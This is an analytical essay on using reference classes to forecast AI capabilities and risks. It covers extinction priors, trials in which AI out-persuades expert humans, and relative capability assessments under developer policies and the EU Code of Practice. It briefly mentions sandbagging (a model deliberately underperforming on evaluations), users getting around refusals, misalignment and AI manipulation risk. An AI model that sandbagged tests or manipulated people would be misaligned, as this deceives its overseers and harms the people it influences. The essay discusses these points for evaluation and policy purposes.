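Some people who trust the record go further and accuse believers in an exceptional AI of making their claim impossible to test. If a critic cites a base rate, the believer can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would not belong to the class the rate describes. If the critic points to bottlenecks that slowed earlier technologies, the believer can say that the system would find a way around them. Nobody has described the system in much detail, so believers can say it differs from any precedent in whatever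 way suits their argument. They can also dismiss the failures of today's models, because their claim is about later ones.

The same critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists still disagree about how much the internet added to output. They argue that if we explain the past so poorly, we should expect to do even worse at deducing how a system nobody has seen will behave.

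This is a fair complaint about claims that specify no system, date or result that would count against them, but those claims could still come true. It is sensible to ask people who believe them to name in advance what would change their minds. Someone who expects the 41st model to be an exception can easily do this by predicting that it will break into a particular test network within ten hours, using a particular harness. That prediction could turn out to be wrong.

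People who trust the record should accept the same rule and keep a label such as "mere text predictor" on a model even if it succeeds.

### Freitas-Groff's priors

In 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff tried to work out what the outside view implies about human extinction caused by superhuman AGI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, starts from a remark by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo that, when people use both methods with equal skill, the outside view "is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". As far as he knew, nobody had collected reference classes for this risk before. These are his averages for extinction within 50 years:

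| Reference class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Other species that died out | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Human extinctions (none so far) | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects, such as car recalls | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Current AI systems | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
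| Other alleged extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, engineered diseases and so on | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes combined | | 3.8% | 0.03% |

He weighted the classes by judgement, giving the most weight to species and then to other extinction threats. He then averaged their estimates using both the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. A very low estimate lowers the geometric mean much more. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, for example, their arithmetic mean is about 5% and their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, he replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate.

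The chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of nearly 1,700, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The method of averaging alone accounts for a factor of more than 100, as the bottom row shows.

The same facts can also produce very different estimates depending on which species the class includes. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only member of the class, the estimate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff noted that other great apes are also fairly intelligent and, to his knowledge, have not wiped out any species. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

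The estimates for earlier inventions have a similar problem. He used the Jeffreys prior, and since no invention has yet caused human extinction, the result depends on how many inventions he counted. It was 0.6% when he counted individual inventions, which corresponds to about 81 harmless ones under that prior, and 6.3% when he counted broad categories, which corresponds to about seven.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the results as a starting point that people should adjust in light of other arguments. At least one of the figures must be wrong. He reports a geometric mean of 0.14% for current AI systems, but the highest estimate that went into it was 0.10%, and an average cannot exceed its highest input.

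The reference classes are more useful for showing what each estimate depends on. People who give a high chance of extinction are probably thinking of what humans did to other animals, while those who give a tiny one are probably thinking of asteroids. Most of the classes don't support odds of extinction above one half, but several imply a risk too large to dismiss. Trusting the record therefore can't settle the matter, because we still need a reason to prefer one of these records to the others.

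### Whether a decision needs a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that no suitable reference class exists for extinction by AI, and that governments should not base policy on any of the published probabilities. They accept that choosing a reference class always involves judgement, and that extinction by AI differs from other risks in degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough to set a price. But they think the extinction of animals and the Industrial Revolution are no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

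Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Without a similar set of past cases or a theory like that, they say, forecasters can only guess. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

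A good record on other questions would not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, some of them enormously, but telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

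Like Hanson, they put the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict AI, but their reason is political. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess does not provide one.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for events without a clear reference class. People who refuse to give a number still make forecasts in words such as "very unlikely", which readers interpret differently. Numbers also make it easier to see how opinions change. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The site's estimate of the probability of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022. This example does less to answer Narayanan and Kapoor than it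 seems to, because they already accept that forecasting works fairly well in geopolitics.

The better reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. If it allows a release, it is treating the danger as small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of possible risks. That is good advice where such policies exist, but there may be no middle course between releasing a model and withholding it.

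A guess isn't reliable just because officials need a probability. It often helps to work backwards from the decision. If releasing a model would be wrong whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 1 in 1,000, officials need only a reason to think the chance is above or below that threshold, not an exact estimate. If they can't find one in the existing evidence, they know what further evidence to ask for.

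### Predicting a capability instead of a catastrophe

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for the students and their essays because, he says, forecasters there have many past cases, the cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and roughly the same forces are at work each time. He denies that these conditions hold for the origin of farming and a self-improving AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that nobody would use the pace of past economic transitions to judge whether one enormous nuclear bomb could kill everyone, and it criticizes Hanson for giving no rule for when such extrapolation is allowed.

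A specific capability comes much closer to meeting Yudkowsky's condition than a catastrophe does. The 40 models all attempted the same task, testers recorded the results, and a test of the 41st will soon show whether the forecast was right. Forecasters who do this often can learn how reliable they are, but they can't get such feedback on forecasts of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction, and would welcome using forecasts of AI milestones in policy.

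They add that the milestone must be meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought this definition of intelligence was too narrow to matter much for policy. A forecast about a simplified hacking exercise has the same limitation.

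The 41 models may still not be like random draws from the same pool, because newer models tend to be more capable. Someone who trusts the record can allow for this by looking at how often new models have succeeded at tasks that every earlier model had failed, instead of how many models have done this particular task. If the last release succeeded at 3 of 30 such tasks, the starting estimate for the 41st model would be about 10%, roughly four times what Laplace's rule gives.

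## The view that a new kind of system falls outside the class

The 10% estimate still depends on treating the 41st model as one more release, much like the last one. Other people question that comparison because they think past failures are evidence about a new case only if whatever caused them is still present in it.

Suppose all 40 models failed to break into the test network. If they failed because they lost track of their plan after about an hour, and the 41st can follow a plan for a week, we can infer little about it from their failures. But if they failed because the network had no flaw that anyone could exploit, the 41st will fail too, however new its design. Both explanations fit 40 failures out of 40, so someone has to look at how the models failed to find out which is true.

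People will rarely be certain why the earlier models failed. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that they failed because they forgot the plan and that the new model has overcome this, and a 50% chance that it succeeds if so. If Laplace's 2.4% applies otherwise, the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.024, or about 17%. An explanation the person thinks is probably wrong therefore raises the estimate to about seven times Laplace's figure.

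The even chance is the weak part of this calculation. No earlier model got past the first hour, so the record has no information about later obstacles. Removing one cause of failure therefore takes the new model out of the old class but doesn't show that it will succeed. If there are three more obstacles and the model gets past each of them half the time, the even chance becomes one in eight, and the overall chance of success falls to about 5%.

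### Choosing the class after the question

In a mailing-list debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*) argued that no past situation is similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. Hanson thought this standard was far too strict. He suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and called it unprecedented, then recording how often the event happened and how long it took.

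This proposal is clever because it treats claims of uniqueness as a reference class. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of the count's result when he picked the class. He asked why Hanson didn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of predictions. Whoever compiled one would have to decide which to include, and someone who expected such predictions to fail would more easily remember the ones that did. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a team planning a new high-school course, which can ask an expert what happened the last dozen times a team tried something similar.

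He refused to say what makes a class "obvious" in this way, because he expected people to twist any list of criteria to suit the class they wanted. That worry is reasonable, but without criteria everyone else has to rely on his common sense. Hanson's count would be more convincing if he first published the rule for including cases and then let someone else collect them.

### Reference class tennis

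In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's class with one of its own, and neither has a way to win the point. He described three classes for an AI that improves itself:

| Player | Reference class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a writer on the forum LessWrong | Beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil | Nothing much will happen, since such beliefs have allegedly never come true |
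| Hanson | Shifts to faster growth, such as farming and industry | The economy as a whole will grow much faster |
| Yudkowsky, if he had to play | The beginning of life and the beginning of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious |

Yudkowsky pointed out that whichever prediction came true, people could say afterwards that AI resembled the class behind that prediction. The resemblance does not help anyone predict the outcome. A wiki page called *inside outside view* gives a more ordinary example in which one person forecasts the effects of the Internet from the invention of agriculture and another from television. If both insist that theirs is the outside view, they cannot take the discussion any further.

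He recommended removing the labels and listing the events themselves. In his summary of Hanson's data, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the population of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the economy now doubles about every 15 years. These look like a series with an obvious next term when they are all labelled "growth". Without the label, a reader may notice that the first figure is for brain size, the next two are for population, and the last is for economic output. The series might still continue, but the reason to expect that is less clear.

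Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant this projection to end the argument, and that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's reasons. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum and cared about how well grounded the concepts were. He asked Yudkowsky to check how well others had forecast with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair request, because an explanation of why the next case will be different is also built from general concepts, and plenty of such explanations have been wrong. Someone who refuses to play reference class tennis can also be criticized for ignoring every past case that counts against them.

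Both sides can make progress by explaining why the cases in their class turned out as they did. Prophecies of a new world presumably failed because nothing was happening that could have brought one about. Anyone who puts forecasts about AI in the same class should argue that nothing happening now could make them come true either, which is a claim about computers that people can check.

### Humans as a reference class

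People who argue that no machine will do something because no person has are putting AI in the same class as humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects this comparison. Its introduction to the dangers of AI, *The Problem*, attributes many human limits to accidents of biology. For example, the birth canal limited the size of human brains, and a wider one would have made it harder to walk upright. An AI developer, by contrast, can sometimes get ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

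MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, that computers can have much larger working memories, and that evolution did not shape the brain for science or mental arithmetic. In issue 462 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark summarizes a Google DeepMind paper that lists similar advantages, including faster input and output, perfect copying, and the ability of copies to share what they learn.

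These differences are real, but each one matters only for failures that the corresponding human limit caused. A small working memory may explain why almost nobody can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head, which a computer does instantly. But a larger memory would not help anyone guess a random 20-character password in three attempts. When no human has managed a feat, we often don't know which of these cases it resembles.

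MIRI also argues from history that once people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better than humans. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any human after three days.

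This is itself an argument from a reference class, and MIRI chose its examples, board games and protein structure prediction. Some tasks fit the pattern less well. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, cites a study in which face-recognition software was about as accurate as trained forensic examiners and people with an unusual gift for faces. The history is good evidence that human ability is not a general ceiling, but weaker evidence that AI will quickly pass the best humans at any particular task.

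### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote. This is a separate reason to suspect that they can't surpass humans, because a perfect imitator of human writers might seem unable to know more than those writers do. Cunningham, then at the Integrity Institute, described five ways a model could surpass the people it learns from.

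The simplest reason is that averaging removes noise. If a crate weighs 100 kilograms and two people guess 90 and 114, they are off by 10 and 14, or 12 on average. The average of their guesses is 102, which is off by 2. The error of the average is never larger than the average error, so a model that consistently gives the average answer will do at least as well as people do on average.

A model can also combine expertise that no single person has. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. The same model will sound like an astrologer on astrology, as Cunningham notes, so this works only where the people who write most about a subject also understand it.

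The third way is interpolation, which means filling the gaps between what different people know. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could answer questions in Catalan fairly well, although only 35 million words of its training text, or 0.02%, were in Catalan. Cunningham infers that it could answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. This is plausible, but the researchers who tested the model did not look for such questions.

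A model may also start with better priors about patterns. Since the 1950s, researchers have found that simple statistical formulas beat experts at some clinical judgements. Cunningham had no clear example for a language model, so he imagined one that has learned from astronomers' records and picked up a cycle they had missed. If someone asks where Venus will be in June, the model might imitate an astronomer and repeat the mistake. If someone asks it to continue a partial observation record for June, it might put Venus in the right place. A tester who asked only the first question would record a failure.

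The last way uses tacit knowledge, which people apply but cannot state. Most of us can recognize a good summary more easily than write one. Researchers took advantage of this by training a model on people's judgements of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the judges rewarded.

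He also distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman", based on the size of a system's errors:

| Grade | The system's error is no larger than that of |
|---|---|
| Weak | A typical person, taking the average of everyone's errors |
| Medium | The average of everyone's answers |
| Strong | The best single person |
| Super-strong | Whichever person is best on each question |

Cunningham thinks that an imitator can easily reach the first three grades through less noise and combined expertise. The fourth requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. A model would have to reach the fourth grade to do what no human can do, even with the right expert for every part of the job, but many dangers don't depend on that. A model that matched an average professional at breaking into networks would still be a problem if thousands of people could run it.

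In 2023, Cunningham found little evidence that imitators had actually beaten the people they learned from, partly because many tests treat human answers as correct and so can't show a computer doing better. In several studies that compared persuasive writing by language models and by people, the models did relatively well but had no clear lead.

### A cause and a prediction

To answer the charge that their claim is untestable, people who believe a new AI system is an exception can predict what it will do. The prediction is more informative if they also explain what stopped the earlier cases and why the new system does not face the same obstacle.

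They can also predict what will happen if someone puts the obstacle back. If the 41st model breaks into the network because it can follow a plan for a week, then erasing its notes every hour should make it fail like the other 40. If it still succeeds, it is an exception for some other reason. Knowing the reason matters because the 42nd model may not share it.

Persuasion is a good subject for this test because people argued about it before there was much evidence. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) listed reasons why AI might persuade better than humans. For example, a system could write many possible replies and choose the best. It would never get tired, would have no reputation to protect, and would often cost less than a person. These are named differences of the right kind, but a list of possible advantages is not yet a prediction with a date and a number.

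Sceptics thought that persuasion, like some games, leaves little room for skill. Two careful players will always draw at noughts and crosses, however brilliant one of them is, while a chess champion can beat almost everyone. The sceptics argued that skill counts most where the rules are clear and luck plays a small part, as in chess and mathematics. Audiences are less predictable. People who notice that someone is trying to influence them often push back, and opponents make the case for the other side.

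On this view, history has no clear example of a person who could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Successful politicians usually rose once, in circumstances that suited them, and hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Once salespeople are reasonably competent, their results depend more on finding the right customers and making many attempts. (Bribery and blackmail can obviously be very effective, so the dispute is about talk alone.)

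One reply is that different persuaders succeed with different people, and a single system could combine their strengths. If each of ten preachers can convert a different tenth of a town, a system that could preach in all ten styles and tell which one each listener needed would convert the whole town. But if all ten preachers convert the same tenth, combining their styles adds nothing.

The reply therefore depends on how much tailoring helps, and the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages adapted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring had only small effects. In the second study, the number of facts in the replies mattered more than tailoring or model size.

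### The persuasion trials

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human opponents than earlier studies had used. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

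In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the policy again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

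| Human persuaders | Number | Points of opinion change | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The first experiment covered the top three rows. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but neither their skill nor these conditions closed the gap.

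The second experiment was designed to close it. The researchers invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect on opinions rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. (The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from an analysis that treats each experiment separately. In that analysis, its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

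The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second, some participants met an AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

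This trial put the obstacle back by slowing the AI and shortening its replies, and the result supports speed and length as the source of the AI's advantage. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. They also found it more human, so seeming human can't explain the original lead. But the restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Making more claims also doesn't make an argument more accurate, and the models' accuracy varied widely.

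Burtell and Woodside had proposed tirelessness as one advantage, but it does not seem to have contributed. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in their results. Someone can correctly predict that a new system will be an exception but be wrong about why.

The third experiment used professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £820,000. In the June 2026 version of the paper, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and talking to one of 18 canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence.

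The June version describes this as nearly three times the effect, and a later revision puts it above three. The ratio is less certain than the AI's lead of 10.8 pence, which has a confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 12.8 pence, which would give very different ratios.

### Better than the best tested, but resistible

The sceptics were wrong if they meant that the best humans were already as persuasive as anyone could be. The AI also outperformed the human persuaders with audiences that started out less favourable to a policy. It led by 8.7 points among participants near the bottom quarter of initial agreement and by 3.7 points near the top quarter, though people who already agree have less room to move.

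But the sceptics can point out that when the AI was held to human speed and length, it did no better than well-prepared debaters, which suggests that it wasn't choosing its words with superhuman skill. World-class debaters also moved opinions less than four points further than random members of the public did, as one would expect if talent has a limited effect.

Applying the result to people outside the trials also means inferring from a record of failure, this time by humans instead of the 40 models. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments scored above the AI, after an adjustment that pulls unreliable scores towards the group average. Even if the trials would have identified anyone better, the rule of three implies that up to about 1.1% of similar people could be better than the AI. The trials might well have missed such a person, because persuaders averaged only 8 to 25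 conversations each, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues put the chance that a new persuader would beat the AI at below 0.1%, but their estimate relies on a statistical model of how much people differ.

The conditions also suited the AI in some ways. The software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept AI-written messages out but may have slowed the human persuaders. All the conversations were in writing, but a person who types 54 words in 95 seconds can speak several times faster, and nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. Any advantage from producing text quickly might therefore shrink in a spoken conversation, or against a friend the listener already trusts.

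In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a human or an AI had caused them, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

These results fall far short of persuasion that nobody can resist. The AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points out of 100 on average, among paid volunteers who heard only one side. More information would probably not increase the effect much. In the second experiment, tripling the number of claims was associated with a gain of about four points. If each further tripling added the same amount, a shift of 50 points would require more than half a million claims in one conversation. Anyone who expects AI to become irresistible needs to name some other cause and predict the result of a trial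 like these.

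## The view that a new model should be compared with models already tested

Both sides in the dispute over which class the 41st model belongs to can argue before anyone has seen its test scores. But a developer usually has some scores, because automated tests are quick to run. Suppose specialists spent months studying the 40th model and concluded that it couldn't break into the test network. The 41st then scores lower than the 40th on tests of programming, computer security and general reasoning. The developer infers that the 41st can't break in either and skips the months of study.

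A relative capability assessment compares a new model with models already tested. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of its member developers' practices, recommends this method mainly for models below the frontier, where it can usually show that a model has not reached a dangerous level. Stronger models need slower and more direct tests.

The Forum describes two ways for a new model to pass. It can be less capable than a model that developers judged safe without any safeguards, or about as capable as a model that safeguards made safe, provided the new one will have similar safeguards. Only the first supports an inability argument. In the second case, both models may have the dangerous ability, and the comparison shows only that the safeguards must handle a similar level of capability. The claim that a new model is "no more capable than one already on sale"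 could refer to either case.

### What the inference assumes

The inability version is short:

1. The reference model lacks capability C.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on a set of tests.
3. So the new model lacks C.

The inference assumes that models with C generally score higher on the tests than models without it. It also assumes that no model with C scores at or below the reference model. The second assumption is easily confused with the first but is much more demanding. Across the population, faster runners tend to be better at football, but the slowest player on a team may be its best. A third assumption is that testers treated both models alike.

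The first line can also be false. If the specialists missed something in the 40th model, the mistake carries over to every model that a developer clears by comparison with it.

Suppose we are 95% sure that the reference model lacks C, 95% sure that C never appears at lower scores, and 95% sure that the testing was fair. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. In the other 14% of cases, at least one assumption fails, and the comparison gives no reason to think the new model lacks C. The model may still lack C in those cases, so 14% is not the chance that it is dangerous.

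### Choosing the tests

The Forum looks for three qualities in a test. Scores should correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about dangerous fields without testing everything in them. The test should still separate strong models from weaker ones. And it should include several phrasings of questions about the same knowledge, so that a model's score doesn't depend on one choice of words.

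The Forum's examples for biology include LAB-Bench, which consists of practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge related to what an attacker might want. For autonomy, it names SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems. Developers add general tests, such as graduate-level science questions, because they can reveal a jump in ability that specialized tests miss.

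The second quality matters because an easy test tends to make new models look safe. If every good model gets about 97% of the answers right, a much more capable model will also get about 97%, and its developer can truthfully report that it scores no higher than the old one. Developers therefore have to keep replacing tests with harder ones.

All these tests are only loosely linked to real harm. Cybersecurity tests often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model looks for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately weakened system. The Forum accepts that these exercises cover only part of what an attacker does. It also concedes that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what they think it does.

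### Treating both models alike

Testing two models differently can create a false difference between them or hide a real one. The Forum advises developers to use the same prompting techniques on both, run each test several times, and compare models at similar stages of development. They should also check whether the test questions were in either model's training data. If they were in the new model's data, its score is too high and the developer may do some unnecessary work. But if they were in the reference model's data, the new model looks weaker than it is, and the developer may skip a test that the new model needed.

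Refusals can also make a new model look less capable than it is. Suppose the reference model answers all 200 questions on a biology test and gets 120 right, or 60%. The new model has had more safety training, so it refuses 60 questions and gets 98 of the other 140 right. Its overall score is 49%, but it got 70% of the questions it answered right. It may know more biology than the reference model, although the questions it refused could have been harder. A user who gets around the refusals can use whatever the model knows. A model might also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging.

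A developer could also mistake a change in testing software for a change in ability, since the same model can get different results on different software, as METR's two estimates for o3 showed. The Forum warns that comparing one's own model with a competitor's published score is risky because companies run and score benchmarks differently.

### Near a threshold

A new model often scores slightly higher than any model already assessed. The Forum thinks the developer should then consider how far the model is from a dangerous level of capability and how reliably its scores predict what it can do in practice. A small rise is acceptable if the model is far below that level, since even a large measurement error would not mean it was close, but the same rise could be enough to reach the level if the model is already near it.

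Small gains also add up. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it and ignores gains of up to two points, then after ten releases the latest model could be 20 points above the only one that specialists examined, without any single comparison raising concern. Developers can avoid this by comparing every new model with the one that specialists examined. They can also require a fuller assessment after a set gain in performance or a set period of time, however safe the model appears. Such a rule, which the Forum says many developers adopt, also helps if abilities arrive suddenly between generations.

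In August 2026, OpenAI thought that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, describes how the company gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached that level. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, so the company had no other Critical model of its own to compare Astra with.

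### When a model can do something new

A new modality, meaning a new kind of input or output, can invalidate the comparison. For example, the reference model might read only text, while the new one can also watch a video of someone working in a laboratory and point out their mistakes. The new model might score lower on every written biology test and still be far more useful to a novice who keeps spoiling an experiment. The written scores would not measure this, because the reference model could not attempt the task.

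The Forum therefore recommends a thorough assessment of any new modality that could help with biological laboratory work, even if the model is below the frontier on general tests. It doesn't recommend this for every new feature. Basic computer use or a longer memory for text may be commercially valuable without giving an attacker much that existing methods don't already provide. To decide whether a change needs a thorough assessment, specialists have to ask what currently stops an attacker and whether the new ability would remove that obstacle.

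### The EU's rules on similar models

The European Union includes this kind of comparison in its guidance for AI developers. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models.

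Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, uses Anthropic's three model sizes to explain the purpose of the similarity rules. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it should not have to repeat most of the work for the two smaller ones.

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define a "safe reference model" and a "similarly safe or safer model" in the appendices to the safety chapter. Both labels apply to one risk at a time, so a model could count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The chapter names four risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

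A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about how it works and behaves. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, it assumes it only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
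- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models is a weak point. According to Campos, companies used to choose which risks to test for, and only some tested for persuasion. A model from early 2025 could therefore serve as the reference for harmful manipulation even if nobody had tested it for that, as long as no evidence against it had emerged. The problem is probably limited, because few of the strongest new models will score below one that old.

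To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must meet three more conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are *all* lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
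- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and nothing else suggests that it has risen.

These rules deal with most of the problems above. The first and third conditions would catch the model that can watch laboratory videos. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

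The word "all" makes the second condition strict. If two models are equally capable and chance alone decides which scores higher on each test, the new one has a 50% chance of passing one test but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten, assuming independent tests and no ties. The allowance for error makes the condition less strict. The rule suits a model that is clearly weaker than its reference, which is also when the inference is most reliable.

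A model that qualifies frees its developer from several duties:

| Duty | When the developer may skip it |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | For any risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | For any risk on which the model qualifies |
| Update the report to the AI Office every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | If the model qualifies on every risk identified |
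| Publish a summary of the report on the model | If the model qualifies |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | If all the company's models qualify |

The developer must still assess the model and explain in its report how both models meet the conditions. But the first two rows remove the outsiders most likely to notice if the comparison was wrong.

Samwald and colleagues also address what happens when a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a danger in it. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped. That is a long time to wait when the developer's model may share that danger. A separate rule shortens the wait in serious cases by requiring a developer to update its report within a reasonable time once it has grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

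The Code uses a different comparison to exempt some models from its security rules. Under those rules, a company need not protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption assumes that a thief would gain little by stealing the model, even if the model could do harm.

### What triggers a closer look

Developers' own policies define when a new model is different enough to need fresh analysis. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months, rather than at each release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes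 misalignment (a trusted AI system working against the people who rely on it) and automated research.

A separate rule covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company decides that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The policy sets no number for "significantly", so Anthropic decides what counts. The test is also looser than the EU's. A model slightly better than its predecessor might not qualify as similarly safe under the Code, yet still not be different enough to need a separate analysis under Anthropic's policy. It would appear in the next regular report, possibly months after its release. Neither rule is unreasonable, but small gains add up over a run of slightly better models.

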